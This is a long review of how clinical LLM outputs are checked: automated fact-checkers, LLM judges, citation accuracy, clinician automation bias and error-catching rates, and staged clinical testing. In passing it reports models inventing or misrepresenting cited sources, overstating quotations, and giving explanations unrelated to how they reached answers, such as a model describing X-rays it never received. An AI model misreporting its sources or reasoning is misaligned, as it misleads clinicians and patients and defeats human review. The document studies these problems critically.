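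Three clinicians also labelled each of the 13,290 statements, and their majority vote usually served as the reference label. On the LLM-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with that label for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%, respectively. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. A typical clinician would probably agree with the majority more often than with one colleague.

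Most claims in the LLM-written summaries were supported, so a checker could also score well without being good at finding the unsupported ones. The clinicians rarely agreed on which claims those were. When at least one of the three labelled a claim from these summaries "not supported", agreement was only 34%. If one clinician disagrees with the other two, one pair in three agrees, so the 34% suggests that this was the typical split.

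Splitting text into claims can create errors. In one case, the model took a sentence that listed several tests and several normal findings, and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. VeriFact also treats the patient's record as true, although doctors sometimes copy old mistakes from one note to the next.

Software can check a claim against a structured table, such as a medication list, by running a database query instead of asking a model to read notes. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an LLM turns a claim into a query, for example to check whether a patient has had a blood thinner in the last 12 hours. The query gives an exact answer, but the LLM can write the wrong query, and the medication list may be out of date.

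A claim can be true even if the patient's notes don't support it. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) checked each fact in the doctor-written discharge summaries of 200 patients against the patients' earlier notes, and found support for only 18.8% of the facts. Doctors include decisions they have just made and things they learned at the bedside, and the database lacks notes from many parts of the hospital. The LLM that did the checking also counted a fact as supported only if a single section of the notes supported all of it, so it could miss facts that depend on two notes together. On these figures, a hospital that flagged every unsupported statement would flag about four in five of the facts its own doctors wrote.

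Dua and colleagues also counted omissions by checking which of the doctors' facts appeared in LLM-written summaries. Of the 6,301 facts that the earlier notes supported, Llama 3.3 70B left out 67%, and Med42-v2-70B, a model trained on medical text, left out 57%. These figures measure differences from one doctor's choice of what to include, so many of the missing facts may not matter. The Llama summaries also contained 3,574 supported facts that the doctors had left out.

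### Hallucinations and omissions in consultation notes

Deciding which omissions matter takes clinical judgement. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that an LLM wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The doctors looked in the transcript for evidence supporting each sentence in the note, then looked for relevant transcript sentences missing from the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

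| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the counts per note are easier to compare. The 1.47% hallucination rate includes about one major hallucination for every five notes, and major omissions were more than three times as common. An earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite estimated that notes written by humans contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The LLM's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, but the two studies may have counted errors differently.

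These averages don't describe any one product, because the 450 notes come from 18 experiments that reused the same 25 consultations with different prompts and workflows. With one structured prompt, 25 notes contained four major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. A revised prompt reduced these to one hallucination and ten omissions. When the researchers instead had the LLM extract a list of facts before writing the note, the totals rose to 25 hallucinations and 47 omissions. Breaking text into facts may help when checking notes, but in that experiment it made the LLM much worse at writing them.

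### Three checks of a cited answer

Many clinical tools cite guidelines or papers, which readers can check. Ashoo describes three checks: that the source exists and contains the information, that the model has interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion suits the patient. For software, it is useful to check separately whether the source exists, because a program can search for a reference in an index without understanding it.

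**A cited source may not exist.** *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 supplied on the intensive care of brain conditions. Of these, 55.0% contained some inaccuracy and 28.3% matched no publication. Tools that retrieve documents before answering should invent far fewer references.

An answer with a bad reference is also more likely to be wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 orthopaedic exam questions, of which it answered 159 correctly. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the correct ones. They found invented or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the correct ones. If those 44 correct answers were typical of all 159, an answer with a bad reference had about a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with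 14% for an answer with accurate references. Checking references therefore helps to identify wrong answers, but half of the wrong answers in this test had accurate references.

**Does the source support the statement?** *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations letter by letter, allowing for small formatting differences, and an LLM judged whether they supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%, and GPT-5.4 had 75.6%.

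Most of the gap came from quotations that were too short. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation supported only the aspirin and the dose, not the 12 weeks. When an LLM searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The nurse could confirm most of these claims, but she would have to open the guideline. More worryingly, about 8% of the model's quoted claims overstated their quotations, for example by making a recommendation stronger or applying it to more patients.

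Models have misreported real sources for years. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that 30% of statements from GPT-4 with document retrieval were not supported by the sources it cited. In September 2026, UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* described misread research and a dangerously high drug dose in OpenEvidence's answers.

**Does the conclusion follow for this patient?** A guideline might correctly advise against scanning people with confirmed migraine who have their usual headache. The headache tool could quote it accurately and still be wrong to advise against a scan, because the woman has no confirmed migraine and this is not her usual headache. To catch this error, the checker has to compare the guideline's conditions with her record. An LLM can attempt that comparison, but the result is another clinical judgment that needs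 as much validation as the original answer.

Companies now sell automated checks. MDCalc's CrossCover, launched in November 2026, compares LLM answers with medical evidence, according to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026). *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity's tool for verifying doses outperformed general models in the company's own research. A hospital should test such a checker on answers with known errors before relying on it.

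### Right conclusions without supporting evidence

A conclusion can be right even when the checker finds no evidence for the reasoning. Ashoo cites *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), in which only 60% to 65% of AI-generated medical assessments had evidence support. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 were judging the risk of bias in 97 published clinical trials, not assessing patients. For each answer, software found the five most relevant passages in the trial report, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported the answer.

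GPT-5's overall judgments of a trial's risk of bias matched the human reviewers' every time, yet the checker found support for only about 63% of them. Some of that gap may come from the checker, since support rose substantially when it was given five passages instead of one and might have risen further with more. Some correct answers also depend on information missing from a report, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and no passage can directly support those answers. The 60–65% figure is therefore better read as the share of answers this checker could confirm than as evidence that the rest were false.

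### LLMs as judges

In all but the simplest of these systems, an LLM assesses whether the evidence is good enough, so someone has to validate its judgments. The usual method is to have clinicians label a sample of answers without seeing the LLM's labels, then compare the two sets.

Overall agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes software that builds timelines from psychiatric records, and 3.96% of the events in those timelines were errors. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the clinicians about 96% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The Gemini 3.1 Pro judge reached a kappa of 0.655, although a low error rate can lower even a good judge's kappa. A hospital would learn more from the share of errors the judge catches and the share of correct statements it wrongly flags.

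The choice of judge can also change how much safer an intervention appears to make a model. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that instructed models to list missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without enough information. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 300 questions each, with and without the prompt. When GPT-5.4-nano, the main judge, scored the answers, the rate of unsafe overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7% with the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers, the rate fell by only 13.1 percentage points.

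Of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano labeled 1,147 unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 labeled safe, while Claude Sonnet 5 labeled only 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano labeled safe. Physicians reviewed 46 of the 1,147 and agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 that all 46 were safe. In a separate sample of 120 answers, physicians labeled 6.7% unsafe and GPT-5.4-nano labeled 44% unsafe.

In a third sample, which Afrasyab had enriched with likely failures, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six answers that most physicians called unsafe. Six is too few to show that it rarely misses unsafe answers, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity extends down to 61%. It wrongly flagged 45% of the safe answers, a specificity of 55%. Yet it flagged only 24.7% of all answers that models gave with the cautious prompt. It probably raises fewer false alarms when an answer sounds cautious, which may explain some of the measured safety gain.

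The prompt also lowered diagnostic accuracy, which neither safety score measured. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 lost about 2 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% to 17% because it mostly stopped giving diagnoses. An LLM also scored these diagnoses, but scoring errors probably don't explain a drop of 58 points.

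Human judges need checking too. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of a sample because the physician had called 87.8% of its answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another sample, and had written nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers.

### Explanations that don't show how the model got its answer

A model's explanation is an unreliable check on its answer, because the model can give a right answer with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it got there. For example, the small model that Asadi and colleagues trained without X-rays explained correct answers by describing X-rays it had never received.

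In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. To test these explanations, they deleted one named concept at a time from the question and asked it again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

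Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models often take shortcuts and justify the answer afterwards, which may be true, but the test can't establish it. A doctor who recognises meningitis from fever, a stiff neck, a rash and confusion would still recognise it without the rash, even though the rash was one of the reasons for the diagnosis. Right answers probably change less often after deletions because easy questions contain several clues that point to the same answer. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the models' answers varied even when the question stayed the same.

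The nurse can still use an explanation as a list of claims to check. If the tool's explanation for a routine appointment is that the pain came on gradually, she can check the record and find no mention of gradual onset.

### When a second model helps

A second model is most useful when its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 messages wrong, and a second model checks them all and wrongly objects to 45 of the 900 right answers. If the second model is also wrong about 10% of the first model's errors, independently of the first, it will catch about 90 of them. It then accepts 865 answers, of which 10 (1.2%) are wrong. If it shares many of the first model's weaknesses and catches only 40 errors, it accepts 915 answers, of which 60 (6.6%) are wrong. In both cases, a nurse reading an accepted answer would see that the two models agree.

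Models share errors. For 35.7% of the guideline questions in the oncology benchmark described earlier, none of the nine models gave the correct answer. If each model had answered only 15.8% correctly, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did, and their errors had been independent, about 21% of the questions would have gone unsolved. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the others, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

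Bolla and colleagues report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. They conclude that agreement can hide different reasoning. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%. The low overlap between models may therefore come mostly from how they name and select concepts, and it doesn't show whether their errors are independent.

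Using a different company's model may reduce shared errors, but both models will still lack any fact missing from the message and will accept a false entry in the record, including one an LLM wrote earlier. Hiding the first answer from the second model helps, since Lopez and colleagues found that a misleading opinion can lead a model away from the right diagnosis. Asking the same model again is a weaker check, as Qwen3-8B's unanimous wrong answers showed. NOHARM's July results showed that the strength of the final reviewer also matters.

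A clinic can measure the benefit of a second model by running both models on past cases with known answers, then counting how many of the first model's errors the second catches and how many right answers it rejects. A check that uses different information will often help more than another model reading the same text. For example, a database query can show that a woman takes sertraline, and a search of her family history can turn up her mother's aneurysm. But these searches can't find out that her pain peaked within seconds if nobody has asked her about it.

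## What clinicians catch when they review outputs

Software can compare a draft with the record, but only a clinician can phone the patient and ask how her headache began. Hospitals and regulators therefore rely heavily on clinicians to review each output before anyone acts on it. To prevent harm, the clinician has to notice that something is wrong, have the time and information to confirm it, and change the decision.

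The success rates at each step multiply. If the nurse notices 60% of the tool's dangerous errors, can confirm 80% of those before her next call, and acts on 90% of the ones she confirms, she prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 43%, of the errors. Most experiments use written cases, in which participants don't have to overrule a colleague or find a free slot on the scanner, so these experiments mainly test whether people notice errors.

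### Diagnosing with flawed advice

Researchers measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, by inserting errors into that advice and seeing how much worse people do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. Half had the original recommendations, and the other half had versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

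Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole gap, it was about 28 points per affected case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

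The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial also can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to automation bias. The results show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

Researchers had seen the same effect in radiology before LLMs became common. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions presented as AI output. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

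Some apparent automation bias is ordinary human error, because a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis as the tool without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic tool built on GPT-4o ran in all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half. When the tool was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the suggestion, and the difference could be due to chance.

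The same doctors did better overall with the tool, listing the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the tool because doctors without it couldn't look anything up. The company that makes the tool also took part in the study.

### Finding errors in AI-written text

Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians in simulated encounters reviewed medical information from GPT-4o and detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher.

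Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are wrong, and reviewers catch 15.8% of the errors. They stop 8 and pass 42, so the error rate among the 992 outputs they accept is 4.2%, only slightly below the original 5%. At one minute per output, the review takes almost 17 hours, or about two hours for each error caught. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 1% of the 950 correct outputs, they discard about 10 correct outputs, more than the 8 errors they catch.

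The 15.8% may be too low for experienced clinicians. In an earlier simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the range as 13 to 15, which means 25% to 35% of the physicians dealt with each error properly. At a catch rate of 30%, the reviewers in the example would stop 15 of the 50 errors and miss the other 35.

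Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since 65% to 75% of the physicians missed each error, many must have edited a draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would overestimate its safety. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

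Other evidence on expertise is mixed. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that radiology readers with more expertise had about twice the odds of using an LLM's advice well. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, residents with more training were much less likely to be misled, but only 20 residents took part. Experience made no difference in a trial of AI for heart sounds, which is described below.

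Doctors could catch more or fewer errors in ordinary practice than the participants did. A doctor who knows the patient may see at once that the draft has the wrong medication, which a participant reading about a stranger could not do. But a doctor who has already read dozens of messages that evening may miss errors. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models' errors may be rarer and harder to spot.

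Confirming and correcting an error also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers also compared drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with clinicians' replies. According to C4TBH, editing a draft could take longer than writing from scratch, because the drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. If a clinic gives a nurse a drafting tool to save time and then allows less time per message, she may have to choose between checking drafts properly and keeping up.

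### When errors are rare

Errors were common in these experiments, appearing in half of the altered set of cases in the Pakistani trial and in four of the 18 draft replies. But in a clinic with a good tool, a nurse might read a hundred drafts before seeing a serious error, and people are worse at finding things they rarely encounter.

The clearest evidence that clinicians miss more when abnormalities are rare comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The images were the same, so the difference came from how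 often the readers encountered a cancer, or from knowing that they were in a test. *The message matters* notes a similar effect in laboratory searches.

Reading a paragraph is different from searching an image, so these figures don't apply directly to AI-written text. A hospital could test the effect by planting errors in 2% of one group's practice drafts and 20% of another's, then comparing the share of errors each group catches.

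If the effect does apply to text, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improved, but patients would still usually be better off. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 30% to 10%. The number of errors that get through per 1,000 outputs would fall from 35 to 9. Even if reviewers caught nothing, only 10 would get through. The danger is that a hospital assumes the old catch rate still holds when it decides to use the improved tool for riskier decisions.

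Omissions are even harder for a reviewer to notice. According to a report in Diagnostic Imaging (July 2026) on an eye-tracking study of radiologists, a scan on which the AI has marked nothing may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer, because the reader may search it less thoroughly. The radiologists handled false alarms comparatively well. For the nurse, the equivalent of an unmarked scan is a tidy draft that mentions no warning signs.

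### Good advice that clinicians don't use

Clinicians can also reject advice that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour in late 2023. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Part of its lead may reflect the prompts, since the researchers had developed theirs carefully and the physicians had to write their own. Physicians in the July version of NOHARM also left out appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4, a much newer model.

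Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professional radiologists combined AI predictions with their own judgement. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own judgement. When both are based on the same image, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

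Reviewers need a way to tell which AI recommendations to doubt, and the usual advice to be more sceptical of AI doesn't give them one. In these findings, more scepticism would have helped the physicians who received flawed recommendations but hurt those who ignored GPT-4's good ones.

### Warning lights from other models

One way to provide this is to put a warning beside doubtful answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The setup partly resembled the trial of 44 physicians, but both groups received the same flawed advice.

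The physicians in the treatment group saw two extra pieces of information. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The second was a rating for each case, averaged from the ratings of three LLMs from different families and shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

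That gain is worthwhile for a display that takes a second to read, but the true effect could be quite small. The trial also can't show which cue helped, because the physicians saw both together. The rating seems the more likely cause, since physicians can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which three cases are wrong.

The researchers also chose which errors to insert into good answers, and other models may recognise these more easily than an LLM's own errors. When models share a mistake, all three may give it a green light, and the physician may then check less carefully than with no light. Before using such a display, a hospital should measure how often it shows green for answers known to be wrong, using errors that the tool made naturally.

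### What explanations do for the reader

Another approach is to show clinicians the model's reasoning so that they can judge it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists working without AI with those given one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the answers.

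| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

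The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise and override the model's errors. That may be true in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. They suggest that a list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

But radiologists who saw almost no explanation followed wrong diagnoses just as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis must therefore come largely from something else, such as GPT-4's higher accuracy when it reasoned step by step. In cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. With 20 cases and 80% accuracy, the 30% figure is also based on only four wrong answers.

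Convincing explanations can also do harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students may have gained less than the radiologists because beginners have less knowledge to test an argument against. For the headache tool, the safest explanation is probably one the nurse can check without being an expert, such as the patient's own words beside each claim.

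### Deciding before seeing the advice

If seeing the AI's answer first biases people, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal, with help from a specialised AI system (not an LLM). Half saw the AI's answer first. The others recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind.

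The AI system's accuracy fell during the experiment, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. On the last ten recordings, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The group that committed first was more accurate before seeing the AI's answers than after, and its unaided accuracy stayed stable throughout the experiment. These participants abandoned correct answers because the AI gave different ones.

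Before the test, the researchers told all participants that the system was 96% accurate, which may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. This is a reason to be cautious about the benchmark figure in Qazi and colleagues' display, at least when a tool's performance may have changed since the benchmark.

Committing first also had no clear benefit when the advice was mostly good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% clinicians scored with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

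The AI-first order was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case versus 688. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds. A triage message takes much less time than these cases, but an extra 92 seconds on each of 5,000 messages a year would add 128 hours.

In this trial, the clinician's answer could also influence the model. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Pasting a decision into the chat therefore makes the second opinion less independent, so clinicians should record their decisions where the model can't access them.

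If clinicians commit to a decision before seeing the AI's opinion, the clinic still gets the record mentioned earlier of how the tool changes decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* also recommends keeping this record. In Everett and colleagues' trial, such records showed that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the clinician saw the AI's opinion. A hospital could keep these records for one week in every ten, which would take a tenth of the time.

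### Other ways to organise the review

The clinic could also have the nurse decide first and show her the tool's advice only when it differs from her decision. She would have much less to read, but she would still do all her own work, and the tool couldn't catch an error that both make. She might also dismiss a useful alert as easily as the false ones around it. Suppose nurses working alone miss two of the 50 bleeds a year, and the tool would flag both. If its advice also differs from their decisions on about 400 ordinary headaches, they get roughly 200 alerts for every missed bleed. None of the trials above tested this design, so a clinic would have to test it first.

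A forced check makes the reviewer confirm one high-risk item regardless of the tool's output, as with the clinic's fixed question about how the headache began. If the question takes 20 seconds, asking it for 5,000 messages a year takes about 28 hours. Unlike general review, a forced check doesn't rely on the nurse noticing that something is missing. However, it only protects against hazards the clinic has thought of, and a nurse in a hurry could tick the box without asking. The trials above didn't test this design either, so the clinic needs the simulated calls described earlier.

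A second human reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each catches 15.8% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.842², or 29%. That is about 15 of the 50 errors in the earlier example, but it takes twice the reviewing time. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because reviewers tend to miss the same fluent, invented details.

Breast screening has much better evidence on second readers. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system, where two radiologists read every mammogram. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. There is no comparable evidence for LLMs that answer any clinical question. The AI in the trial was specialised software for one task, and researchers could use later follow-up to check which cancers it had missed.

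Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's advice with their own judgment properly, hospitals should assign most cases either to a human or to AI, rather than to a human with AI help. This avoids the errors people make when weighing the AI's advice, but it requires knowing in advance which cases the AI can handle alone. The headache tool's confidence scores don't yet identify those cases, and one wrong assignment could be fatal.

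### Noticing that a tool has got worse

Hospitals may also expect clinicians to notice when a tool starts to fail. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the system went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings, and in the final block even the displayed picture of the heart sound came from a different recording. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported unprompted that the system's reliability had declined. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

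Participants didn't learn during the test whether their answers were right, which made the decline harder to see. But Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians can trust a wrong label even when they see the outcomes. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictional patients labelled by an AI system as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The label was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

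After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient recovered. They still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and at the end they judged it much more effective in the first group (69.5 out of 100, against 51). In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise this. Part of the difficulty is that physicians who trust the label treat more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and so see more recoveries among them, which makes the label look right.

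A triage nurse gets even less feedback on her decisions. If she tells a patient with a bleed to wait, the patient may go to another hospital, and she may never learn about the bleed. Someone therefore has to collect outcomes across many patients to detect a decline in a tool's performance.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers can only catch errors if they can still do the task themselves, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. Sánchez cites one colonoscopy study that measured this. After endoscopists began routinely using AI to spot growths called adenomas, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before.

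The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. Sánchez considers the drop a signal that needs further testing. The software marked spots on a video, and the result may not carry over to LLMs that suggest diagnoses or draft notes. A hospital could measure the effect by giving its clinicians the same kind of test, without AI help, before it introduces the tool and a year later, ideally alongside a group that doesn't use the tool.

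### How much to expect from review

There is a good case for keeping a clinician in the process. A model has only the information someone has entered, while a nurse can hear fear in a patient's voice and ask another question. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given background information about the patient. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that human and AI errors only partly overlap, so each can compensate for some of the other's. Even in Schlicker and colleagues' final block, when the AI was always wrong, participants rejected its answer more than half the time, whereas a fully automated system would have been wrong every time.

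But a policy that makes the physician responsible for every answer assumes that physicians will catch a much larger share of errors than clinicians did in any of these studies. Clinicians missed most of the errors in AI-written text, training didn't reliably protect them, and committing to an answer first didn't help. Where the model was better than the people checking it, as in Goh and colleagues' trial, involving them also meant losing some of the model's right answers. Developers and hospitals therefore shouldn't justify a weak tool by saying that someone reviews its answers.

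The clinic can also use the simulated calls in its hazard table to measure how well nurses catch the tool's errors. The calls should include serious errors of a kind the tool has made, mixed with a much larger number of sound drafts. If the nurses correct 24 of 30 such errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. At the lower end, nearly four in ten of the tool's serious errors would still reach patients.

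## Testing in clinics, from silent running to randomised trials

Simulated calls can show how often nurses catch the headache tool's errors, but the nurses know the callers aren't ill. Testing with patients usually has three stages, so that a clinic can find obvious problems before they hurt anyone. The last column of the table gives a suitable reporting guideline, a checklist of what researchers should disclose when they publish a study.

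| Stage | Who sees the output | What it can show | What it can't show | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers only | Whether the tool works on live data | How people respond to it | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Supervised pilot | Patients or clinicians, with someone ready to step in | Whether people can and do use it, and common problems | Rare harms, or better health | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | One of two or more groups | Whether it changes care or health | Effects too small or rare for the trial's size | CONSORT-AI |

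### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patient data, but clinicians can't see its output. The headache tool would rate the urgency of each message as it arrived, while the nurses worked as usual. The clinic would then follow up every patient to find out who had a bleed.

Silent running can reveal problems that don't occur with past cases. Some patients send their message in two parts, or write before anyone has updated their medication list. The clinic can count how many messages the tool fails to process and how many patients it would send to hospital. If the tool would send 40 of the roughly 100 patients who write each week, the clinic can find this out without overcrowding the emergency department.

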